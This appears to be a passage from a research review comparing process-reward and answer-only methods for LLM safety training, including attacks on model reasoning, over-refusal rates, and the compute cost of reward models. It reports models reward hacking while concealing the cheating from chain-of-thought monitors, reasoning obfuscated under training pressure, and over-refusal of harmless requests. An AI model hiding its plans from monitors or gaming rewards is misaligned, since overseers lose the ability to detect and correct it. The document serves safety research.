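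Two invented responses to the gas request each have ten sentences of reasoning and end in the same refusal, which scores 0.95. In one, the model recognises the danger in the second sentence, and the classifier gives the reasoning 0.9. In the other, the model works out the proportions first and recognises the danger in the eighth sentence, and the reasoning gets 0.4.

| Recognition | Reasoning part | Answer part | SARA reward | Answer-only reward |
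|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence | ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.475 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Eighth sentence | ½ × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.060 | 0.475 | 0.535 | 0.95 |

An answer-only reward does not favour either response, while SARA's reward clearly favours early recognition. However, the algorithm applies the total reward to every token, so it does not single out the sentences about proportions.

The researchers trained two distilled DeepSeek models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They compared SARA with STAR-1, SafeChain and SafePath, which fine-tune a model on written examples. The first three result columns show results on StrongReject under attack. The last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in OR-Bench that the model answered, so a low figure indicates over-refusal.

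| Model and method | Safety-aware reasoning | Safe answers | Consistent | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 53.4% | 87.9% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| 8B, STAR-1 | 35.5% | 88.2% | 54.7% | 49.9% |
| 8B, SafeChain | 23.6% | 80.8% | 46.7% | 83.2% |
| 8B, SafePath | 27.2% | 81.5% | 47.9% | 75.4% |
| 8B, RECAP | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| 8B, SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% | 91.2% |
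| 14B, before training | 32.9% | 53.7% | 74.4% | 97.8% |
| 14B, STAR-1 | 32.9% | 47.3% | 72.2% | 90.2% |
| 14B, SafeChain | 37.7% | 63.6% | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| 14B, SafePath | 34.5% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 66.1% |
| 14B, RECAP | 70.9% | 99.0% | 80.5% | 99.6% |
| 14B, SARA | 77.0% | 95.9% | 84.7% | 96.8% |

SARA produced the safest reasoning on both models, while RECAP produced the safest answers. On 313 requests, the 8B model gave eight unsafe answers with SARA and two with RECAP, and the 14B model gave thirteen with SARA and three with RECAP. RECAP would therefore protect a user who never sees the reasoning slightly better.

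The reward itself may explain the loss. SARA can give 0.5 both to a harmful answer with perfect reasoning and to a perfectly safe answer whose reasoning never recognises the danger. RECAP would give the first about 0 and the second about 1. STAIR's formula always scores a safe answer above an unsafe one.

Training the 8B model with separate parts of the reward gives a clearer view of what each part does. These results are again under attack:

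| What the reward scored | Safety-aware reasoning | Safe answers | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer safety (RECAP) | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| Safety of the whole reasoning | 64.2% | 99.4% | 84.4% |
| Early recognition | 71.6% | 93.3% | 81.5% |
| All three (SARA) | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% |

Rewarding only the safety of the whole reasoning, not the answer, produced answers as safe as RECAP's and achieved nearly all of SARA's gain in consistency. Rewarding only early recognition of danger produced more safety-aware sentences but the least safe answers, so a model can evidently learn to name a danger early without always acting on it.

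The benefits depended heavily on the attack. On ordinary harmful prompts from the SafeChain dataset, SARA and RECAP scored almost the same on the 8B model for safety-aware reasoning (72.8 and 71.0 percent) and consistency (96.4 and 96.3 percent), and RECAP's answers were safer (98.8 percent, against 95.4 percent for SARA). The misleading starts seem to be part of the reason. Without them, SARA reached 89.0 percent safety-aware reasoning on these prompts, against 75.2 percent for RECAP, but SARA became weaker under attack.

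The attack in the main test also closely resembled the training, because Zhou and colleagues generated the misleading openings for both in the same way. Against a different attack on the model's reasoning, which neither method had used in training, the model trained with SARA gave safe answers 52 percent of the time and the one trained with RECAP 50 percent. On the 14B model, both methods scored 56 percent. If better reasoning made answers more robust, one would expect the benefit to appear against an unfamiliar attack like this one.

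For ordinary users, SARA's most useful result is its lower rate of over-refusal on the 8B model, which answered 91.2 percent of the OR-Bench requests after SARA training and 67.0 percent after RECAP. The reasoning reward probably didn't cause this directly, because SARA applies it only to harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, another judge model scores only the answer and penalizes refusals. On the 14B model, which rarely over-refused to begin with, SARA did slightly worse than RECAP on this test.

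### One judge for training and measurement

The same judge model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, identifies safety-aware sentences for SARA's recognition reward during training and measures safety-aware reasoning afterwards. A policy that learned to write sentences this judge flags as safety-aware would score better on that measure even if its reasoning had not become safer in any broader sense. The consistency score has the same weakness because it relies partly on the same judgment.

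Zhou and colleagues checked for this by having two models that played no part in training measure the reasoning again.

| Judge | RECAP, under attack | SARA, under attack | RECAP, ordinary prompts | SARA, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 57.8% | 75.1% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 67.1% | 82.4% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.3% | 72.5% | 74.8% | 72.0% |

Under attack, SARA led by 17.3 points with the training judge and by 15.3 and 18.2 points with the two new judges. Its lead is therefore unlikely to come merely from exploiting one judge's quirks. On ordinary prompts, SARA was ahead with one new judge and behind with the other, so there is no clear difference between the methods.

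A model might still exploit the definition by learning to write, out of habit, the kind of sentence all the judges looked for, without otherwise reasoning differently. SARA's score for the safety of the whole reasoning should discourage this, because harmful planning after the stock sentence would lower the reward. Publishing that score from an outside judge would show how well it worked. The human check doesn't settle whether models exploit the definition either. People agreed with the judge on 93 of 100 responses, but those responses came from the 14B model under ordinary prompts rather than attacks.

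The answer-safety results are less vulnerable to this problem because one classifier, Granite Guardian, was used to reward the answers in training and another, Qwen3Guard, was used to measure their safety. The finding that SARA's answers were slightly less safe than RECAP's is therefore more reliable than the size of the improvement in SARA's reasoning.

### Rewarding reflection in mid-answer

Some attacks hide a harmful request inside a puzzle or another task with several steps, so that the model uncovers the request only after it has started working. STAIR was weak against these attacks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *REFLECTOR* that a Llama model trained with STAIR resisted only 55.8 percent of attempts with one such attack, up from 10.0 percent for the original model.

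REFLECTOR trains a model to stop when its response turns harmful, write a marked reflection that names the danger, and then change course. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 1,500 attack examples with reflections written by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a harmless final answer and 0 for a harmful one. A reflection adds 0.3 to the reward if the answer is harmless and subtracts 0.3 if it is harmful.

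| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reflection, harmless answer | 1.3 |
| No reflection, harmless answer | 1.0 |
| No reflection, harmful answer | 0 |
| Reflection, harmful answer | −0.3 |

The bonus does not depend on what the reflection contains, so an empty remark followed by a refusal gets the same reward as a careful analysis. This is closer to an outcome reward with a bonus for format than to a reward based on the quality of the reasoning.

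The full method resisted 92.3 percent of attempts with the puzzle-like attack, compared with 83.7 percent without the bonus. On harmful prompts from real conversations, the figures were 81.2 and 72.4 percent. Raising the bonus to 0.8 did not improve safety further and lowered general knowledge scores from 45.2 to 42.2 percent.

The experiment is weak evidence for the value of the bonus, however, because some of the figures may be wrong. On three of the five tests, the results without the bonus are identical to two decimal places to those of the model before reinforcement learning. On the other two they are worse. The earlier model, for example, had resisted 88.2 percent of the puzzle-like attacks. Either answer-only training had no effect on three tests and did harm on two, or some of the figures were copied from the earlier model. The first explanation is hard to believe, because when Ma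 and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the original model without the fine-tuning stage, resistance to the puzzle-like attacks rose from 10.0 to 87.9 percent.

### Search agents

Steps matter more directly in an agent, because a step can be an action. A model that would refuse a harmful request may still break it into innocent-looking searches and assemble the results. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that turning Qwen2.5-7B into a search agent raised its rate of harmful answers to one set of requests from 24.7 to 37.3 percent.

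COMPASS uses a tree search to find sequences of actions that end in harm. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rates how far each search or reading step advances the harmful goal. On harmful paths, COMPASS selects the first risky action, the next action and the final answer. The original model writes a safer alternative to each, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with step-level DPO. COMPASS differs from STAIR in judging the steps themselves, and from SARA in applying the training signal to particular steps.

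Shen and colleagues compared this with DPO on the final answers only, and with plain fine-tuning on the safe versions. The table shows their results, averaged over three sets of harmful requests and three sets of factual questions.

| Training | Harmful answers | Factual questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 28.4% |
| Fine-tuning on safe versions | 12.7% | 25.5% |
| DPO on final answers | 26.3% | 30.4% |
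| DPO on steps (COMPASS) | 18.0% | 35.3% |

Step-level training cut harmful answers by about eight percentage points compared with answer-only training, and it also improved factual answers. This is the strongest result for process supervision among these studies because it measures the answers that users receive. Part of the effect came from the agent searching less. The COMPASS agent averaged 2.6 steps on one set of harmful requests, compared with 3.8 for the agent trained on final answers, so it found less material it could misuse.

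Plain fine-tuning, the simplest method, still had the lowest average rate of harm. It beat COMPASS on two of the three sets of harmful requests, by 3.5 to 16.6 percent on one of them, and did worse only on the set that relies most on disguised requests. But it made the agent's factual answers worse than those of the untrained agent. COMPASS offers a better balance between safety and usefulness.

Training COMPASS also took only 22.2 GPU hours, including 15.7 for the search and the labels. SafeSearch, a PPO method that rewards final answers and individual search queries, took 174.6 GPU hours and produced harmful answers 20.0 percent of the time.

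### Choosing answers with a safety PRM

A PRM can also make a model safer without changing it, by picking the best of several responses. *AURA*, by Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, does this for requests that are dangerous because of the situation, such as a driver asking for help replying to a message. Its 7-billion-parameter PRM rates each step for logical coherence and for safety. GPT-4o supplied nearly 209,000 step labels for the training data.

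AURA first has the model draft two responses, criticise them and add the criticism to the prompt. The model then writes up to eight new responses, and the PRM picks the one with the best average step score. A judge model counted a response as safe if it was at least as safe as the reference responses in the dataset. The safety rate rose from 28 to 71 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 11 to 69 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

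Without the self-criticism, the rates were only 34 and 15 percent, so the PRM contributed little on its own. It did more when combined with self-criticism, where going from two candidates to eight raised the rate for Qwen from 52 to 71 percent. On two tests with attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the full system cut successful attacks on Qwen from 15 to 8 percent on one and from 20 to 12 percent on the other.

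Adak and colleagues argue that outcome reward models miss dangers that arise in intermediate steps. But they did not test an outcome reward model as the selector, and one might have done as well choosing among the same eight responses. AURA is therefore evidence that selection and self-criticism help, but not that the selector needs to score steps.

### When tentative thoughts count as errors

Judging the reasoning can also backfire, because good reasoning often includes ideas that the writer later rejects. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* while training models to make fewer false statements. A judge model split each response into claims and checked them against reference texts. The main part of the reward was 1 if every claim passed and 0 otherwise.

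They compared a version that checked every claim in the reasoning and the answer, one that checked only the answer, and one that checked the model's own summary of its reasoning. Checking the full reasoning improved results on questions about a supplied document but worsened them on LongFact, a test of general knowledge, and took far more computing. They suspect that the judge treated tentative or later corrected thoughts as false claims. If a model wrote that a treaty dated from 1912 and then corrected itself to 1913, it could lose the whole reward because of the discarded date.

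The chosen method, checking summaries, had no consistent advantage over checking the answer alone. On the LongFact knowledge test, 51.5 percent of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses had no false claims with summaries, compared with 43.0 percent with answers alone. On FactScore, another knowledge test, the shares were 10.0 percent with summaries and 21.2 percent with answers alone. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the two versions were within three points of each other on all three tests.

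The study was about accuracy rather than harmful requests, but a safety judge faces a similar difficulty. A model may need to consider how someone could misuse its help before it decides to refuse, and a strict judge could mark that analysis as unsafe. SARA's reward somewhat discourages such analysis, because every sentence before the first safety-aware one lowers the recognition score. This is reasonable for prompts already known to be harmful, and SARA applies the score only to those. It would be harder to justify for a question about medication doses, because a careful model should think about such a question before judging it.

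### What outcome labels can teach about steps

A theoretical result suggests that step labels are less essential than they seem. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared a learner that sees a reward for every step with one that sees only the total at the end. They proved that the extra data the second learner needs grows at most as a power of the number of steps, even though the number of possible step sequences grows exponentially.

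Intuitively, a learner can work out what each kind of step is worth without step labels if enough responses share steps. For example, if two responses differ in only one step and their total rewards are 3 and 1, that step accounts for the difference of 2.

The theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, that the training data cover the situations and steps a good policy would encounter, and that the learner can represent the true rewards. It concerns only the amount of data needed and does not guarantee that a practical algorithm such as GRPO will extract the information efficiently. Step-level training could therefore still work better in practice, as it did in STAIR.

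Safety training can easily violate the first assumption. If the outcome label covers only the final answer, the total leaves out any harm in a plan that precedes a refusal, so no amount of data would reveal it.

An outcome label can cover harm in the reasoning if the judge reads both the reasoning and the answer and gives them a single score. In SARA's tests, which come close to this case, one safety score for the whole reasoning, without sentence-level judgments, raised consistency under attack from 70.9 to 84.4 percent. The full reward, which includes a sentence-by-sentence judge, reached 85.3 percent.

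## Does rewarding the reasoning make it less useful for oversight?

Rewarding reasoning that looks safe can make it less useful for oversight. The clearest evidence comes from a small training run at Google, in which the share of cheating that the model didn't mention in its reasoning more than tripled. But rewarding only the answer can change the reasoning too, and one recent process reward made the reasoning more informative.

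### The argument from readable reasoning

Developers read a model's chain of thought to see what it is doing, usually with the help of a second language model, called a monitor. A model is monitorable to the extent that overseers can catch it doing something undesirable. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI found that monitors that read the reasoning work better in practical settings than monitors that see only the model's actions.

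The main safety argument against process rewards has nothing to do with cost:

1. The chain of thought helps overseers only if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour.
2. A process reward for safety scores the written reasoning, not the computation behind it.
3. A policy can raise that score by planning less harm, or by writing less about the harm it plans.
4. Both changes earn the same score, so training can reinforce either one.
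5. A process reward can therefore make the reasoning look safer while making it a worse guide to what the model will do.

If a process reward penalizes steps that work out the proportions for a poisonous gas, the policy might stop working them out, or it might keep doing so without writing it down. In the second case, a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss the warning sign. Policies trained with PRMs in mathematics similarly learned to write steps that scored well without solving the problem.

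Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Also in 2025, OpenAI researchers found that training pressure on a model's reasoning can make that reasoning a less reliable sign of misbehaviour.

The severity of the problem depends mostly on the third premise. If the policy has to write out the proportions to get them right, a reward that removes the text also removes the plan. If it can work them out without writing, the reward may remove only the evidence of the plan. The risk is also greater if the policy can easily reword its reasoning. OpenAI studied both abilities in 2026.

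### How much control models have over their reasoning

The first study, from March 2026, was OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from five established tests and adding an instruction about the reasoning to each, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid a certain word. A model's controllability score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

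All 13 models in the study did badly at following instructions about their reasoning, and the frontier models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. They were better at following instructions about their output. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the conference paper on the study, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5 percent of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome".

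Larger models had somewhat more control, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that a monitor was reading their reasoning raised their scores only slightly.

OpenAI considered these results reassuring because a model that can't avoid a word on request probably can't disguise a plan either. But testing whether a model can follow an instruction about wording is only an indirect test of whether it can hide a harmful goal. Training with a process reward also changes the wording directly, so it doesn't rely on the model's ability to follow instructions. OpenAI acknowledged that direct pressure on the reasoning could reduce monitorability even when controllability is low.

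Controllability soon rose. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI attributes the increase to greater capability and denies putting direct pressure on the reasoning.

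In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how each stage of development contributes to monitorability. It measured monitorability indirectly, through controllability and through how well a model performs without written reasoning.

| Change in development | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that makes the model better at predicting text | Better performance without written reasoning |
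| Some changes to the network's architecture | Better performance without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on text that other models wrote | Can increase controllability |

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March study, but that result came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics tasks, so it was weak evidence about frontier models, which train on many kinds of task.

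Others have reached similar conclusions. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that models that predict text better are consistently more able to work without written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, found that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

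These trends make the argument against process rewards stronger for frontier models than for the small models used in most safety experiments. An 8-billion-parameter model probably depends heavily on its written reasoning, so a reward for safe reasoning may change its actual plans. If a model can do much of its reasoning without writing it down, the same reward might change little more than the wording.

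### What happened when rewards depended on the reasoning

Google measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. Over the run, features of the model's solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while words about hacking became 61 percent less common in its reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

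If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that read only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement while the cheating got worse. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that grading the reasoning caused the difference, although the effect may be larger or smaller in other models.

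Accidental cases at OpenAI look less worrying. In some recent training runs, judge models that were supposed to see only the output could also see the reasoning. OpenAI discovered this with an automated scan. It found that seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the judges' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its monitorability score.

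Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, examined this evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It mostly agreed with OpenAI, and found that the tests removed about 80 percent of the concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. But the tests could have missed small effects. One of the affected judges scored 1.5 percent of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of those, and the judge lowered the score only then, the lower scores would affect 15 rollouts in every million. That is too few to show up in the average scores, but in a very large training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood Research estimated about a 3 percent chance that the models had learned to suppress such mentions.

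OpenAI's judges received the reasoning by mistake and seem to have largely ignored it. SARA deliberately bases half of the reward for every harmful prompt on the reasoning, so Google's run is probably a better guide to its risks than OpenAI's accidents are.

### What developers say about grading reasoning

In its March study, OpenAI restated a commitment to "not applying optimization pressure directly to the CoTs" of its frontier reasoning models. It also promised to report controllability in the system cards of future frontier models, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models whose reasoning OpenAI had accidentally shown to its judges.

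The policy protects evidence that OpenAI relies on elsewhere. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In November, the company described monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable.

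Anthropic has also treated exposing the reasoning to the reward function as an error. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that this accidentally happened to about 8 percent of chains of thought during the training of Claude Mythos. The same fault affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier fault had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures then.

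Outsiders can't easily tell from a finished model whether its developer graded the reasoning. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, who ran the March study with OpenAI, hypothesized that such grading might explain why Claude Sonnet 3.7 had more control over its reasoning than later Claude models. Another possible explanation is that the later models had more reinforcement learning on checked answers. If OpenAI's account is right, GPT-6 Astra's high score also suggests that controllability can rise without direct grading.

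### Answer-only rewards also change the reasoning

Training can change a model's reasoning even when the reward ignores it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training one can also affect the other. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tested this with a puzzle about which objects would set off a detector. The reward penalized the word "detector" in the output but ignored the reasoning. The researchers checked whether the word also became rarer in the reasoning, and concluded that pressure on the output alone can make the reasoning less transparent.

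Outcome rewards can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents this improvement as a by-product of reinforcement learning with checked answers. Whether monitorability improves or worsens may depend on which behaviour is rewarded or penalised. The policy has no reason to avoid any subject in its reasoning when it is rewarded for correct sums, but a penalty for mentioning something in the answer might teach it to avoid that subject in its reasoning too. Safety training often uses such penalties because it teaches models to withhold harmful details.

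Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that this spillover, along with training on text from earlier models, affects monitorability more than the small accidental exposures did. It therefore warns against focusing too much on keeping the reasoning out of the reward. But in Google's comparison, the model started mentioning its hacks less often only when the reward depended on the reasoning, so grading the reasoning directly can add its own risk.

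### The case for rewarding reasoning anyway

Supporters of process rewards reply that answer-only training leaves unsafe reasoning in place. Zhou and colleagues found unsafe reasoning even in gpt-oss-20b, the most consistent model they tested. They compared its reasoning with its answers on harmful requests from the SafeChain dataset, and in 5.8 percent of responses one was safe and the other unsafe. The rate rose to 10.8 percent when an attacker wrote the opening of the reasoning.

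Whether harmful content in the reasoning matters depends on who reads it. If users can see the reasoning, harmful instructions do the same damage there as in the answer. But if the developer hides the reasoning from users and monitors it, a harmful plan before a refusal is a useful warning, and training the model not to write such plans could do more harm than good.

A more promising reply is that a process reward can credit the model for recognizing harm instead of penalizing it for what it writes. SARA's recognition score works this way, so the model doesn't have to leave out harmful thoughts to score well on it. But the model could add a stock warning out of habit, which would give overseers false reassurance. The reply also covers only part of SARA's reward, because SARA's rating of the whole reasoning does penalize harmful content.

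Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a process reward that avoids judging safety at all. It rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

For example, suppose a policy refuses half of a set of borderline requests. Someone who hasn't seen the reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will refuse a given request. If the reasoning lets them predict correctly 90 percent of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning carries 0.53 bits of information about the answer. A safety warning that appears in every response carries none, because it doesn't help anyone predict the answer.

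This reward needs no labels or monitor, so the policy isn't trained to satisfy a judge. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through earlier training, which in one case was training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the reward helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the answer.

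The result weakens the claim that any reward on reasoning harms oversight. It doesn't show that rewarding safe-looking reasoning is harmless, because Bakker and Anwar reward reasoning for being informative. A harmful plan that leads to a harmful answer can be as informative as a careful refusal, so their method helps overseers catch an unsafe model but doesn't directly train the model to be safe.

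### Testing for cosmetic improvement

Zhou and colleagues checked SARA with outside judges, which can reveal when a policy exploits one judge's quirks. But every judge reads the same text, so wording that misleads one may also mislead the others.

Examining a model's internal states avoids relying on the text it writes. Zhou and colleagues compared these states for harmful and harmless requests, but only in models without SARA training. Repeating the comparison on one model after SARA and after RECAP, the answer-only method, would show whether SARA made it recognise harm earlier. Even that result wouldn't be conclusive, because a model must also recognise a harmful request to know when to add a stock warning.

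A better test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the process reward and one with an answer-only reward. Researchers would measure each copy's harmful behaviour without using its reasoning, then check how much of that behaviour a monitor can catch from the reasoning. If the process reward reduces harmful behaviour and the monitor still catches as large a share of what remains, the improvement is real. If the reasoning looks safer but the monitor misses more, at least part of the improvement is only in how the reasoning looks.

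Google's comparison comes closest to this test, but it measured reward hacking rather than responses to harmful requests. The tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* could form part of the method, since they detected simple models deliberately trained to obscure their reasoning. Bakker and Anwar also used probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal state for signs of unsafe behaviour. The probes predicted unsafe responses better after the model was trained with Bakker and Anwar's reward, which suggests that the training changed more than the wording. For SARA, the outside judges tested only the wording.

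## How much memory and computing time does a stored reward model take?

A frozen reward model the same size as the policy takes up only 6 to 10 percent of the memory that the models use during training. Removing a reward model saves about half of that memory only if it is many times larger than the policy. Computing time varies more. A reward model that reads each response once adds roughly a tenth to the time of a training step, while one that writes out its own reasoning or keeps training alongside the policy can add far more.

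### Four kinds of cost

People who object to "storing" a reward model may mean the disk space, GPU memory, computing time or labels it needs. Disk space hardly matters, because a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 GB, which costs about 30 cents a month to store at typical cloud prices.

GPU memory is far more expensive, because the model occupies it for as long as it stays loaded. The same 16 GB takes up a fifth of an 80 GB GPU. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model of that name, assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, a fifth of a GPU costs about $290 a month.

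The computing time goes to scoring every rollout. A small reward model that checks each sentence separately can use little memory but take a lot of computing time, because it may run many times per response. Labels are an expense before training, and methods without a stored reward model often need them too.

### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter policy

Training a parameter takes eight times as much memory as storing it. The usual training algorithm, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients (the directions of change that training computes) and one of their squares. In the common mixed-precision setup, the memory per parameter adds up as follows:

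| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Weight, 32-bit copy | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

An 8-billion-parameter policy therefore takes 128 GB during training. A frozen model of the same size takes only 16 GB, for its 16-bit weights. PPO also trains a critic, while GRPO doesn't have one. The next table gives the totals in gigabytes, first with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and then with a 70-billion-parameter one, which takes 140 GB.

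| | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 128 | 128 |
| Critic | 128 | none |
| Reference model | 16 | 16 |
| Total without a reward model | 272 | 144 |
| Total with an 8B reward model | 288 | 160 |
| Saved by dropping the 8B model | 6% | 10% |
| Total with a 70B reward model | 412 | 284 |
| Saved by dropping the 70B model | 34% | 49% |

Dropping the critic from PPO saves 128 GB, eight times as much as dropping the smaller reward model. Much of the memory that developers save by moving from PPO to a simpler method may therefore come from dropping the critic rather than the reward model.

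Dropping the 8-billion-parameter reward model may not free a GPU. Software such as DeepSpeed ZeRO-3 splits models across several GPUs, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) used it to train PRMs on four 80 GB GPUs. By this sum alone, GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter policy needs two 80 GB GPUs with or without that reward model. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model it needs four, so dropping the larger model would halve the number.

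The sum leaves out two large items that make the reward model's share of the total even smaller. One is activations, the intermediate results that the network keeps until it has computed its gradients. The other is the generation cache, which holds information about the text so far and grows with every token. In a model built like Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long. If an 8-billion-parameter model generated 16 rollouts of the maximum length at once, the cache would take 69 GB, more than four times the memory of the reward model.

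### One pass or many

Scoring every step of a response takes about as much computing time as scoring the whole response with a model of the same size, because a process reward model can score all the steps in a single pass. In most language models, the internal state at a given token depends only on the text up to that token, so one pass over a ten-step response gives the same scores as ten separate passes, each covering one more step than the last.

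A forward pass through a reward model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a 1,000-token response, that is about 16 trillion operations, whether the model is an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM). If the response has ten steps, a PRM with a small classifier head applies the head ten times instead of once, which adds less than a millionth to the total.

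Implicit PRMs take more computing resources because their reward is a ratio of two probabilities. As *The Weakest Link Tells It All* notes, the calculation uses both a trained model and a reference model, so each response normally goes through two networks. Many training setups already compute the reference model's probabilities for the drift penalty, so they need no extra pass. Yuan and colleagues found that they could leave out the reference model without losing accuracy when scoring finished solutions.

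Judge models that write out a critique are slower than models that only output a score. A scorer can process all 1,000 tokens of a response in parallel, but a judge has to generate its critique one token at a time. Although a 300-token critique adds only about 30 percent to the arithmetic, it requires 300 more passes through the model, one after another. Judging many responses at once makes better use of the GPU but doesn't reduce the number of sequential passes each critique needs.

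SARA, the method that rewards both safe reasoning and safe answers, shows how these costs accumulate. Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with three scorers:

| Scorer | What it judges | Memory at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 8B | Safety of the reasoning and of the answer, on harmful prompts | 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | Each sentence of the reasoning, on harmful prompts | 40 GB |
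| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | Over-refusal in the answer, on harmless prompts | 64 GB |

The scorers together take 120 GB, nearly as much as the policy. SARA's training algorithm uses no critic and has no drift penalty, so the scorers would make up about 48 percent of the 248 GB total if all the models stayed in memory. For ten sentences of reasoning, the 20-billion-parameter judge may have to answer ten queries, while the 8-billion-parameter classifier answers two.

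The largest of the three models scores only answers. An answer-only version of the same reward would drop the 20-billion-parameter judge and save 40 GB, but would still need the other two models. Most of SARA's scoring memory therefore goes to large judges, whether they assess reasoning or answers. Scoring the reasoning affects computing time more than memory, because it requires queries for each sentence.

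### Measured training times

PRIME gives the clearest measurements of what a process reward adds to a training step. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, designed it to work without step labels. Its implicit PRM starts as a copy of the policy and gives each token the reward

reward = 0.05 × ln(probability under the PRM / probability under the reference model)

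If the PRM gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.035. The two models start out identical, so every token reward is initially zero. In each round, a program checks the final answers, and the PRM trains on the results to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. PRIME then adds the token rewards to the outcome reward.

Cui and colleagues timed PRIME against RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's score with the average of the others in its group. In their test, RLOO scored rollouts only by the program's check of the answer. Wu, Liang and colleagues later compared PRIME with GRPO in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The table shows seconds per training step.

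| Method and source | Generation | Process reward or scoring | Policy update | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO (Cui) | 282.4 | 0 | 157.9 | 90.4 | 530.7 |
| PRIME (Cui) | 281.7 | 150.9 | 156.6 | 91.1 | 680.3 |
| GRPO (Wu) | 195.7 | 0.07 | 76.4 | not listed | 272.3 |
| PRIME (Wu) | 210.8 | 475.1 | 381.9 | not listed | 1,068 |

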